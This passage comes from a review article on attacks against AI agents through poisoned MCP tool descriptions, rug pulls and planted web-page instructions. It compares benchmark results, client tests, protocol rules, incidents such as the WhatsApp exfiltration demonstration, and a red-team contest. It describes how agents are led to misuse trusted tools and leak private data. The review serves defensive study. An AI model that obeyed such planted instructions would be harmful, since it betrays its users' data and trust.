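This makes the attack hard to see. Even if a harness requires the user's approval before a new tool's first call, the user never sees an approval prompt, and the log lists only tools the user already trusts. The attacker also gains those tools' permissions, such as reading files or sending mail, without requesting them. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that is tricked into misusing its permissions.

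Wang and colleagues divide their attacks into three classes:

- Explicit-trigger function hijacking (224 cases): the user asks for something the poisoned tool claims to do, and the agent makes an unrelated call to a powerful legitimate tool.
- Implicit-trigger function hijacking (548 cases): the poisoned tool poses as a background process that the user never asks for, and the agent makes the unrelated call while doing other work.
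- Implicit-trigger parameter tampering (725 cases): the agent makes the call the user wanted, but with an argument changed to suit the attacker.

These counts add up to 1,497, not 1,348, so one of the published totals must be wrong or refer to something else. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 drafted the cases, and the researchers checked by hand that a legitimate tool on the server could do what each attack required.

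The tool lists are real, but the researchers scored only the call the model proposed. In deployment, a server might reject that call or a harness might ask the user about it first.

### Results by attack class and reasoning mode

Parameter tampering succeeded most often, at 46.7%, followed by explicit hijacking at 36.7% and implicit hijacking at 26.7%. A simple average of the published results for each model gives about 47%, 31% and 27%, which keeps the same order but narrows the gap between the two kinds of hijacking.

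Wang and colleagues think that tampering works best because the call still matches what the user wanted, which makes the change harder to detect. Tampering is also easier for the agent, because it only has to alter one detail of a call it was already going to make, whereas hijacking requires an extra call to a different tool. With the plain version of each payload, GPT-3.5-turbo followed 1.2% of implicit hijacking attacks and 19.3% of tampering attacks. The extra call may well have been too hard for such a weak model.

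The 20 settings cover 16 models because the researchers ran four sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning mode on and off. In reasoning mode, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

| Model | ASR, reasoning off (%) | ASR, reasoning on (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 41.8 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.1 | 27.1 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.7 | 58.5 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.2 | 50.6 | 33.4 |

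Reasoning made every size much more vulnerable. This is the cleanest comparison in the benchmark, since both columns come from the same trained weights.

Agents almost never refused, and the highest refusal rate, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was below 3%. When an attack failed, the agent had usually done the user's task as if the malicious text weren't there. In 18.9% of failures, the agent called the poisoned tool, which the researchers score as a failure because such a call is less stealthy. If that share held across the whole benchmark, counting these calls as successes would raise the average success rate from 36.5% to about 48%. This is an upper limit because in the explicit class the user asks for exactly what the poisoned tool offers, so the agent may call it only to follow the user's request.

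The averages also pool three versions of each payload, a plain one and two with stock reinforcing text. The reinforcement raised the overall average slightly, but one version cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate for parameter tampering from 47.7% to 6.4%. This may be because the text resembles familiar attacks that the model was trained to resist.

### Dividing by valid outputs

Wang and colleagues exclude malformed outputs when they calculate attack success rates, which raises the rate most for models that produce few valid outputs. Suppose two models each carry out the attack in 30 of 100 runs. If one produces valid output in every run and the other in only 60, they score 30% and 50%, although an attacker would gain the same from both.

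The rule makes sense for studying what a working agent decides to do, but it overstates the risk of deploying an agent that often doesn't work. It also affects the comparison of strong and weak models, because a weak model's low score in MCPTox can still result from choosing the wrong tool or filling in the wrong argument, but not from malformed output.

### Payloads moved from outputs into descriptions

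MCPTox includes a small experiment relevant to every comparison between tool descriptions and tool outputs. Wang and colleagues took the malicious instructions from InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark that hides them in tool outputs, and put them in tool descriptions. Qwen3-8B followed 0.1% of them with reasoning on and none with reasoning off.

The researchers' explanation is that a tool's output is the newest text in the context when the agent reads it, while a tool's description is one of many that stay there. In their view, an instruction written for tool output therefore has little connection to the user's later request when it is placed in a description.

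They treat the result as a finding about benchmarks of indirect injection in general. But they moved payloads from only one benchmark and tested them on one small model. The experiment also lacks the measurement that would show a drop:

| Payload (Qwen3-8B, reasoning on) | In a tool's output | In a tool's description |
|---|---|---|
| From InjecAgent | Not reported | 0.1% |
| From MCPTox | Not reported | 41.8% |

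The right-hand column shows that MCPTox's payloads work far better in tool descriptions than InjecAgent's do. To show that InjecAgent's payloads failed because they were moved into descriptions, the researchers would also need to know how often Qwen3-8B obeys them in a tool's output. If it rarely obeys them there either, the move explains little of the failure.

The single template that Arman and colleagues used on both surfaces still averaged 31.5% in descriptions, so shared text does not always fail there. More likely, a payload's success depends on how well it fits its surface, which makes rates from different benchmarks very hard to compare. A gap between MCPTox's 36.5% and a lower figure from a tool-output benchmark would reflect different payloads as well as different surfaces. Reusing one benchmark's payloads on the other surface doesn't solve this, because payloads written for one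 surface put the other at a disadvantage.

### MCP Security Bench: attacks at each stage of a tool call

In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the tools as well as listing them. The team, which is not the one behind Agent Security Bench, collected 304 working tools from 25 MCP servers, made 405 malicious variants and built 2,000 attack cases around 65 user tasks. For most attacks, they judged success by inspecting the agent's workspace afterwards, for example to see whether a phone number in a file had changed.

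The attacks cover three stages: planning, when the agent reads the tool descriptions; invocation, when it fills in a tool's parameters; and response handling, when it reads what the tool returned.

| Stage | Where the attack sits | Mean ASR of ten models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Instruction in a tool's description | 20.2 |
| Invocation | Parameter the tool doesn't need | 76.5 |
| Response handling | Malicious tool's output, posing as the user | 45.7 |
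| Response handling | Malicious tool's output, posing as an error | 39.2 |
| Response handling | Poisoned data returned by an honest tool | 20.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models are least secure at the invocation stage, but the attack at that stage is much milder than the others. The malicious tool declares an extra parameter for the name of the language model, and the attack succeeds if the agent fills it in. For eight of the ten models, the success rate equals the share of user tasks completed under this attack. Agents that managed to call the tool generally gave the name, so the 76.5% mostly measures their ability to call it.

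The gap between 20% and 40% or more could come partly from whether the malicious tool still works. A tool with a poisoned description does its advertised job, but in the response attacks that pose as the user or as an error, the tool never does. The agent can't finish the user's task with it, and following the planted instruction may look like the only way forward.

The results for individual models are more informative than the averages:

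| Model | Description (%) | Output posing as user (%) | Output posing as error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5 | 7.5 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5 | 48.9 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4 | 65.6 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6 | 91.8 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 63.9 | 27.2 |

GPT-5 followed the instructions in about half of the poisoned descriptions and almost none of the poisoned outputs, while GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B showed the opposite pattern. Arman and colleagues found the same split, with GPT-5.4 more vulnerable to poisoned descriptions and the same two older models more vulnerable to poisoned outputs. The two teams used different payloads, tasks and harnesses, so either result is much less likely to be due to the quirks of one template.

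### MCP-TDP: 32 cases with checked side effects

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) introduced a smaller benchmark in *When the Manual Lies*, called MCP-TDP for "tool description poisoning". They ran each of its 32 cases five times on eight models from 2024 and 2025. The cases run in an isolated container, where scripts and human checkers look for traces of the attack, such as a new file or an entry in a server's log. Attack success rates were far higher than in the other benchmarks, ranging from 72.3% for Qwen3-32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o and averaging 88%. The agents usually finished the user's task too.

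Liu and colleagues also compared two routes into the agent's tool list. Attacks through a newly added tool succeeded 82.8% of the time, compared with 95.2% for attacks through an altered version of an existing, trusted tool. They suggest that agents, like people, give familiar tools less scrutiny. The evidence for this is weak because the gap amounts to only about two cases per model if each route had 16 cases, a number that fits the reported rates, most of which are multiples of one sixteenth. If the two groups of cases also had different goals, that alone could explain the gap.

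The exact percentages deserve some scepticism. Five of the six risk categories show a rate of 98%, which requires at least 40 runs in each, or 200 in total, but each model had only 160 runs. The main result doesn't depend on such small differences.

Several models appear in more than one of the three benchmarks, always with the payload in a description:

| Model | MCPTox (%) | MCP Security Bench (%) | MCP-TDP (%) |
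|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.8 | 2.6 | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 14.0 | 1.0 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3 | not tested | 89.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.5 | not tested | 84.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9 | not tested | 90.0 |

GPT-4o-mini looks very vulnerable in MCPTox and nearly immune in MCP Security Bench. Incompetence can't explain its low attack success rate in MCP Security Bench, because it completed 94% of the user tasks during the same attack. The results evidently depend so much on the payload, the attacker's goals and the scoring method that none of these figures can be treated as the model's overall vulnerability to tool poisoning.

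### Are more capable models more vulnerable?

Wang and colleagues write that more capable models are often more susceptible to poisoned descriptions because the attack exploits their skill at following instructions. Zhang and colleagues describe an inverse relation between capability and security, and Liu and colleagues call it a "Paradox of Capability". *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025), another benchmark on real servers, also reports that models that complete more tasks tend to resist fewer attacks.

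The claim has an obvious problem, which is that carrying out an attack is itself a task. An agent has to accept the planted instruction and then manage to execute it:

$$\text{ASR} = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{tries})$$

Suppose two agents each try to follow the instructions in a poisoned tool description in 60% of runs. If the weaker agent succeeds in half its attempts and the stronger one in 95%, their attack success rates are 30% and 57%. The stronger agent is more dangerous to deploy, even though it is no more likely to try to follow the instructions.

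In MCP Security Bench, the correlation between a model's attack success rate and the share of user tasks it completed is about 0.8 across all attacks, but about 0.06 for attacks through descriptions alone. The second figure is very imprecise because it comes from only ten models, and an attack can itself stop an agent from finishing the user's work. Still, there is no sign in the benchmark that more capable models are more prone to tool poisoning in particular. Qwen3-8B completed 88% of the user tasks and followed 1% of the poisoned descriptions, while Claude 4 Sonnet completed 63% and followed 67%.

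The rankings in the other two benchmarks don't fit the claim well either. Wang and colleagues name o1-mini and Phi-4 as examples of powerful models, but Phi-4 has only about 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, also a small model, scored 61.8%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most capable models they tested, scored slightly below average. Vulnerability also didn't rise steadily with size among their Qwen3 models, since the 14B model was less vulnerable than the 8B model and the 235B model was less vulnerable than the 32B model.

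Liu and colleagues base much of their case on GPT-4o, which they describe as the leading model for reasoning, although it was the oldest of the eight models they tested. They attribute Qwen3-32B's 15% attack success rate on command execution to its inability to follow the steps of the attack. That may be right, but the model completed 99% of users' own requests in that category, and it obeyed 96% of attacks on files, compared with 65% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

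Reasoning mode is better evidence because the underlying model stays the same. When Zhang and colleagues also tested it on Qwen3-8B, the average attack success rate rose from 47.2% to 57.1%, but the share of user tasks completed rose proportionally more, from 51.2% to 65.0%. The extra successful attacks could therefore come from greater competence alone. Competence is less likely to explain the MCPTox results, because an attack there succeeded if the model merely proposed the call, and reasoning tripled Qwen3-8B's rate. Reasoning did make these models follow poisoned descriptions more often, whether by making them more obedient or by helping them work out what the instructions meant.

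### What tests of 2026 models found

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in July 2026. They tested each model in 12 harnesses, including a bare connection to the model. In 26 scenarios the payload was in a tool's description, and the other 19 used parameters, tool responses and other channels. Overall, 22.9% of attacks succeeded.

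| Model | ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 34.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7 |

The newest Claude models were the most resistant, much as they were to payloads in files and messages, which suggests that capability alone doesn't make models vulnerable. Mistral Large 3, however, was twice as vulnerable as its predecessor and more vulnerable than the much smaller Ministral. Shaikh and Montaruli infer that a developer's investment in alignment predicts resistance better than a model's size or age. They didn't measure that investment, but the results do show that newer or larger models aren't always more vulnerable.

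Low rates for weaker models are harder to interpret. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how many tasks each model completed without an attack, so Gemma 3 27B may have resisted or may have struggled to use the tools. The same doubt applies to DeepSeek-R1, whose rate fell from 70.9% in MCPTox to 3.6% here. The Claude results are stronger evidence of resistance, since Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 runs (42%) and cited the poisoned description, whereas refusal rates in MCPTox were below 3%. However, Sonnet 5 obeyed in ten runs, including four in which it first identified the text as a prompt injection.

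The choice of harness made less difference overall. Nine of the twelve harnesses had average rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, although the rate for one model, Llama 4 Maverick, varied by 36.5 points across those nine.

Shaikh and Montaruli say their study is the first to confirm real execution and that earlier benchmarks measured only whether a model proposed the harmful call. That is true of MCPTox, but MCP Security Bench and MCP-TDP both checked side effects. Their own standard is also looser than "real execution" suggests. Of 2,113 successful attacks, 12.1% delivered the planted secret to the researchers' server, and another 23.0% made some contact with that server. In the rest, the agent made a call aimed at the attacker or read a planted file, with no transmission confirmed. In 1,067 cases, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call and sent nothing. Counting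 these cases is reasonable because a real attacker's tool would have kept the data. But MCPTox counts only calls to legitimate tools, and under that rule about half of the 2,113 successes would have been failures.

Other 2026 tests also show no steady rise in vulnerability. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) covers tools that web pages offer to an agent. The average success rate of five attacks that work through a tool's description fell from 53% on GPT-4o to 37% on GPT-5.4, and from 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 18% on Claude Opus 4.6. But one of the five rose from 30% to 50% on the newer Claude model. Two other attacks, which depended more on a malicious tool being present than on its wording, still succeeded an average of 94% and 100% of the time against the newer models.

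*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering several attack surfaces, reports attack success rates of 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as legitimate steps in its task and carried them out alongside the user's work, as the capability claim predicts. It finished the user's work in 94.3% of attacked runs. GPT-5.4's lower rate suggests that a developer can reduce this failure without making the model less capable. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a report on a public competition, similarly finds that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability.

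## From the WhatsApp demonstration to deployed MCP clients

Most people use an agent through an application such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. The application connects to MCP servers, displays some of what they supply and asks the user to approve certain actions. Developers call it an MCP client, although strictly the client is only the component that talks to a server. The benchmarks of poisoned descriptions mostly tested models without these approval steps. In Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 2025), Beurer-Kellner and Fischer demonstrated an attack that got past the approval steps.

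### A tool that changed after approval

In the demonstration, the user has connected an agent to two servers. One lets the agent read and send WhatsApp messages, and the user has good reason to trust it. The other belongs to an attacker and offers a tool that returns a random fact.

When the attacker's server first starts, it supplies a harmless tool description, which the user sees and approves. The second time, it keeps the tool's name but replaces the description with one that tells the agent how to use the other server's tool for sending WhatsApp messages. When the agent next sends a message for the user, it redirects the message to the attacker and adds the chat history already in its context.

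The agent sends the stolen messages through WhatsApp without ever calling the attacker's tool. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer point out that sandboxing the attacker's server would not have helped, because the attack relies only on the server's text.

Several parties trusted something at different moments:

| Moment | Who trusted what | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | The user trusted the description on the screen | The server could replace it later |
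| Second launch | The client trusted the server's new description | It passed the text to the model without telling the user |
| Request to send a message | The model trusted the description as guidance on using its tools | The guidance concerned another server's tool |
| Confirmation | The user trusted the dialog to show what the agent would send | It showed an unfamiliar number and only part of the message |
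| Tool call | The WhatsApp server trusted the agent to act for its user | The agent was following the attacker's instructions |

The user had approved a tool description that was no longer in use. Some clients showed descriptions at installation but, according to Invariant Labs, did not notify users of later changes. Security researchers call changing a description after approval a "rug pull."

Approval was also the wrong check, because it governs whether a tool may run, and the malicious tool, like the poisoned tools in MCPTox, never had to run. A client could have blocked this attack by withholding the changed description from the model until the user approved it, provided the user read it carefully.

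Cursor and Claude Desktop asked for confirmation before each tool call, so the user had a last chance to stop the theft. But the dialog named the trusted WhatsApp tool, and the visible part of the message looked ordinary.

An attack can also work without changing the description. Two weeks later, Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) described planted instructions that take effect only when a chosen phrase comes up in conversation, and then direct the model to forward the conversation so far. A client that asked for fresh approval after every change would not catch this, because the description never changes.

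Invariant Labs reported that its attack worked in Cursor, which shows that the attack was possible against a real client. It did not report how often the attack succeeded.

### The same theft without a malicious server

Two days after publication, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer added a second experiment, in which the user has installed only the trusted WhatsApp server. The attacker sends the user a WhatsApp message containing malicious instructions, which the agent reads when it lists recent chats. This environment injection led the agent in Cursor to leak the user's contacts.

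The researchers had to adapt the payload from the first experiment to the surrounding data, and even then they found the attack slightly harder. They suggested that models may give tool outputs less authority than tool descriptions, and that outputs are less prominent in the context. This was only an informal version of the comparison that Arman and colleagues later made, because the researchers tested one client, changed the payload and gave no count of attempts.

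The first attack requires the victim to install the attacker's server, while the second, sent in a message, requires only the victim's phone number. The second could therefore be more dangerous even if it succeeds less often.

### Seven clients and four attacks

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2025 test of seven clients, each connected to the researchers' own malicious server. The server's four poisoned tools were meant to make the agent read private files, log the user's activity, display a disguised link, and download and run a script. The researchers graded a result as safe if the client or model prevented the attack, partial if the attack ran with warnings or limits, and unsafe if it finished undetected.

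| Client and version | Model | Private files | Logging | Disguised link | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop 0.14.4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Continue 1.2.10 | Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Claude Code 2.0.25 | Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Gemini CLI 0.9.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cline 3.34.0 | Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
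| Langflow 1.7 | Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
| Cursor 1.6.45 | Several, default setting | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Huang and colleagues report attack success rates from 0% for Claude Desktop (none of four attacks) to 100% for Cursor (all four). The paper gives one grade for each of the 28 pairs of client and attack, but no number of repetitions, so a second run might have changed some of the grades. Claude Desktop's 0% also leaves out a mild partial result, in which the logging tool never ran automatically and the model would use it only if the user asked.

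The script test may partly measure whether clients follow ordinary user instructions. Cursor and Cline ran the script "when explicitly instructed", and in the Claude Desktop example, the user typed the suggestion. This is the only test Cline failed.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, because the same model gave different results in different clients. Their list of versions doesn't support this well. Cursor, by far the worst client, chose among several models, and Langflow ran the older Opus 4. The three clients that ran only Sonnet 4.5 each had three safe results and one partial. Huang and colleagues also attribute the safe results on private files to the model's refusals. Running Sonnet 4.5 in Cursor would have shown how much of the gap between Cursor and those three clients came from the client.

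The client's design did affect the results of some tests. Gemini CLI and Claude Code run in a text terminal, which can't hide a web address behind a label. Continue displayed the disguised link, but the true address appeared when the user hovered over it. Five of the seven clients accepted tool descriptions without checking them, and the other two, Cline and Gemini CLI, made only partial checks. In Claude Desktop and Cline, users still had to scroll sideways to read long values in the approval dialog. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer had pointed out the same weakness in Cursor seven months earlier.

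Huang and colleagues disclosed their findings to the affected companies but report no fixes. The tested versions are now over a year old, so the grades are a poor guide to how the same clients behave today.

### MCPSecBench: more trials, broader definitions

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPSECBENCH*, ran each attack 15 times on three platforms: Claude Desktop with Opus 4.5, an OpenAI client with GPT-4.1, and Cursor 2.3.29 with its automatic choice of model. A language model judged the results. Many of the 17 attacks exploit network connections, configuration files or software flaws. These five are the closest to the attacks compared elsewhere:

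| Attack, as the benchmark names it | What the attacker controls | Claude Desktop (%) | OpenAI (%) | Cursor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The user's prompt | 0 | 26.7 | 100 |
| Tool shadowing | A tool's description | 20 | 53.3 | 6.7 |
| Tool poisoning | A tool's description | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rug pull | A server that turns malicious after first use | 93.3 | 73.3 | 93.3 |
| Indirect prompt injection | A file the agent reads | 33.3 | 0 | 26.7 |

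In the prompt-injection test, a tool's description forbids using the tool, and the user tells the agent to ignore that rule. Claude Desktop always refused and replied that it had to follow the description. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treats descriptions as fixed system instructions. Following the description protects a secret in this test, but it would help the attacker in the WhatsApp demonstration. A perfect score on this test therefore does not show that a client resists poisoned descriptions.

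The benchmark also uses "tool poisoning" in a narrower sense than usual. The malicious tool's description is written to match the user's request especially well, and the attack succeeds if the agent picks that tool over a legitimate one. Agents are supposed to choose the tool whose description fits best, so a 100% success rate is unsurprising. It shows that the agents had no way to tell which provider to trust.

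Tool shadowing is closer to the WhatsApp attack, because a malicious description makes the agent follow a legitimate tool call with a second call that alters the result. The attack succeeded in only 6.7% of Cursor's runs, which Yang and colleagues attribute to a limit on consecutive tool calls rather than better detection. Yet they count the other 93.3% as refusals. This refusal rate is misleading, because their own rules classify technical failures as execution errors.

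The low rates for indirect injection have a similar explanation. GPT-4.1 never refused the planted command, but every attempt to carry it out failed because of an error in a file path. Claude Desktop refused in 13.3% of runs and Cursor in none. If every run without a refusal was an attempt, the agents tried to obey in 87% to 100% of runs.

The rug-pull results are the most directly relevant to approval. The server behaved well at first and later tried to steal data, and all three platforms usually complied. With 15 runs per platform, the difference between rates of 73.3% and 93.3% could easily be chance. The test changed the server's behaviour, but not necessarily its description. In one refusal shown in the paper, Claude objected to an odd request, in which the user had given a file name where the tool expected a city, rather than to a change in the server.

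The platforms' averages over the benchmark's seven attacks through servers are almost equal, at 78.1% for Claude Desktop and 75.2% for each of the other two. But Huang and colleagues put Claude Desktop and Cursor at opposite extremes. The two studies tested different versions, models and attacks, and neither justifies a general ranking of clients.

### What the specification says about trust and consent

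The first version of the protocol's specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), states that applications must obtain the user's explicit consent before calling any tool, and that users should understand what a tool does before authorising it. The user in the WhatsApp demonstration consented to the call that sent the messages, so a client could have followed the consent rule and still allowed the attack.

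Twelve days before the demonstration, the protocol's revision of 26 March 2025 introduced a rule that clients must treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Annotations are optional labels that state, for example, whether a tool only reads data or can also delete it. They are separate from the description, the free text that Beurer-Kellner and Fischer poisoned.

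Under the general principles in the November 2025 revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations" should be considered untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This broader wording plausibly covers the free text too, but "should" makes it a recommendation, since technical standards use "must" for requirements.

Neither rule specifies what a client should do with a description it doesn't trust. The model needs the description to use the tool, so the client must either give up the tool or expose the model to whatever the description contains. The specification also doesn't define what makes a server trusted. According to a Model Context Protocol draft from 2026, the protocol itself cannot enforce these principles, and developers should build consent into their applications.

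The current rules for tools, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), are more specific. They recommend, but do not require, that clients make clear which tools the model can see, ask for confirmation of operations, and, to prevent data theft, show the user a tool's inputs before the call. If Cursor's dialog had displayed the whole WhatsApp message, a user might have noticed the chat history in it.

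### What changed in July 2026

The 28 July 2026 revision of the protocol removed sessions, so each request now stands on its own, and tightened the rules for logging in to servers (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). None of the listed changes requires providers to sign their tool descriptions, or clients to keep the approved version or ask for approval again when the text changes.

Some of the new rules affect changing descriptions. A server's list of tools may still change over time and vary with the user's permissions, but it must no longer differ from one connection to another. Invariant Labs had warned that a malicious server could activate its attack only for chosen users, and the new rule forbids one way of doing that. However, a malicious server can break the rule, and the specification does not require or recommend that clients check for violations.

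A server that supports change notifications should notify subscribed clients when its tool list changes, and the clients then fetch the new list. Clients are not required to tell the user, and an attacker has no reason to announce the change. Servers must also state how long a client may treat the list as fresh. This could delay a malicious description, but it is not a security control because the server sets the period.

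According to the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026), tools that display their own interfaces declare the templates beforehand so that the application can check them for security before anything runs. Tool descriptions also arrive before a tool runs, but the model reads them immediately, so they have to be checked before they reach the model.

The stricter login rules address other attacks, such as one server impersonating another during authorisation. The security company Akamai says the revision removes major risks, including session hijacking, but warns that features such as interactive interfaces create new openings for attack if developers do not secure them.

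### Who is responsible

Huang and colleagues place the vulnerability entirely in the client, which passes the server's text to the model unchecked.

The protocol's maintainers also leave the decision to clients. Model Context Protocol (2026), a March post on tool annotations, recounts a disagreement from when annotations were first proposed. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use information it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it, based on what the client knows about the server.

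The post concedes that, in practice, most clients treat installation as the sign of trust and make no further distinction. The user therefore decides only once whether to trust a server, based on what it shows at installation. The WhatsApp attack exploited this arrangement, and a user can hardly be held responsible for text that the client replaced without notice.

The maintainers reply, fairly, that labels in the protocol could not have prevented the attack, because a dishonest server can label a destructive tool as harmless. The post therefore advises client developers to rely on firm controls, such as sandboxes and network restrictions, for anything that must be guaranteed. It adds that the danger depends on the whole session, since users combine tools from several servers. A tool that reads private messages becomes much riskier beside one that brings in outside text and one that can send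 data out. Only the client can detect that combination, which is the best argument for making it responsible. But a sandbox around the malicious server would not have stopped the WhatsApp theft, so the control would have to apply to the tool that sends data out.

Client makers have not agreed on how strict to be. According to the same post, developers of autonomous agents think confirmations slow agents down and prefer sandboxing, while companies that deploy agents internally want additional labels. GitHub and OpenAI have jointly proposed labels for trust and sensitivity after finding gaps in their own products. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft belong to a group working through such proposals. These companies build both clients and servers, so they would have to supply honest labels as well as act on them.

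On the day of the July release, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced that support was coming to all Claude products and highlighted the stronger authorisation. Authorisation establishes which server a client is talking to and what the user lets it do, but not whether the server's descriptions are safe to follow. The protocol's official Security Best Practices also emphasises authorisation. It is written mainly for people who implement logins, run servers or evaluate security, and the "confused deputy" it describes is a server tricked during authorisation, not a model misled by a description.

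### Which cases are real incidents

Lists of MCP attacks often mix thefts with demonstrations. Zealynx's *WhatsApp MCP tool poisoning attack*, an entry in a library of AI security cases, labels the Invariant Labs experiment an "incident" with the status "Confirmed". The researchers confirmed that the attack works, but only on their own set-up, and the entry names no victim. Docker's series *MCP Horror Stories* openly combines breaches with research and argues that it doesn't matter whether attackers have used a method yet. That may be reasonable when deciding what to defend against, but not when estimating how often such attacks occur.

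Cases also differ in whether the attacker has to persuade a model at all:

| Case | Planted instructions | Malicious code | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp demonstration, 2025 | Yes, in a tool description | Only to switch the description | Researchers' experiment |
| Slack server leak | Yes, in content the agent reads | No | Researcher's experiment |
| WhatsApp server flaw, 2026 | No | No | Vulnerability record |
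| The postmark-mcp package, 2025 | No | Yes | Package in public use |

The last case is a real attack by a malicious tool server. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, a server that let agents send email, had begun secretly copying every message to an outside address. As in the WhatsApp demonstration, the server worked normally until users had come to trust it. But here the server's own code copied the messages, so the attack would have worked with any model, however well trained to resist injection. Inspecting the tool's description would not have revealed the copying, though reviewing the code of each update could have.

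In the Slack case, by contrast, the server was benign. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory*, a post on a security blog, concerns a Slack server that Anthropic wrote but no longer maintains. An agent that obeys a planted instruction can post a link containing private data, which Slack's automatic link preview then sends to an outside server. The post demonstrates this attack with test data.

The 2026 WhatsApp flaw differs from the 2025 demonstration because it required neither a poisoned tool description nor a malicious server. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, describes a WhatsApp MCP server that accepted commands on the user's computer without checking who sent them. Other software could use the server to send messages and steal files. This was an ordinary programming error, and version 0.2.1 fixed it.

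Of these four cases, only postmark-mcp was a confirmed attack on real users, and it involved no planted instructions. That is only weak evidence that attackers haven't planted instructions in tool descriptions, because a theft like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration would appear in the logs as an approved call to a trusted tool.

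## Instructions in web pages: contests, developers' tests and attacks in the wild

Someone who connects an agent to an MCP server has at least chosen the server, whereas an agent that browses the web reads text from people its user has never heard of. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel in Lisbon. The harness sends the model each page the agent opens, as text or as a screenshot, and the model replies with clicks and keystrokes. A hotel's page may contain material from the hotel, past guests and advertisers, any of whom could include a payload without knowing who will visit.

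The damage depends on what the agent can access. Many browsing agents work in the user's browser, which is logged in to their mail, bank and shops, and those sites can't easily distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's. Browsers normally keep websites separate, so code on a hotel's page cannot read the mail in another tab. An agent that reads both tabs bypasses this separation. A logged-in browser also gives the agent the combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", which is private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

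### Direct and indirect attacks in the 2025 contest

Public contests pay outsiders to attack agents, and they test far more kinds of attack than a benchmark with one fixed payload. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest held in March and April 2025 on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents running 22 models, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Participants could message the agent directly or plant instructions in data it would read.

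| What the attacker wanted | Direct ASR (%) | Indirect ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leak confidential information | 7.8 | 29.8 |
| Adopt a conflicting objective | 7.0 | no figure |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2 | 36.8 |
| All | 5.7 | 27.1 |

Indirect attacks did better than direct ones in every category that had figures for both. The gap was widest for prohibited actions, the category closest to what a hijacked browsing agent would do.

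Direct attacks worked far better than indirect ones in Agent Security Bench. The most likely reason for the reversal is that the user in Agent Security Bench was innocent, whereas the contest's participants played malicious users who wanted the agent to break its developer's rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. Developers train models heavily to refuse such users. Contest participants also chose their own methods, so the people who made the indirect attacks may have been more skilled.

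The contest's rates divide successes by user sessions, and a session could include several messages. Across both kinds of attack, the rate was 12.7% per session but about 3.4% per attempt (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts). The table's rates therefore can't be compared with per-attempt rates from other studies.

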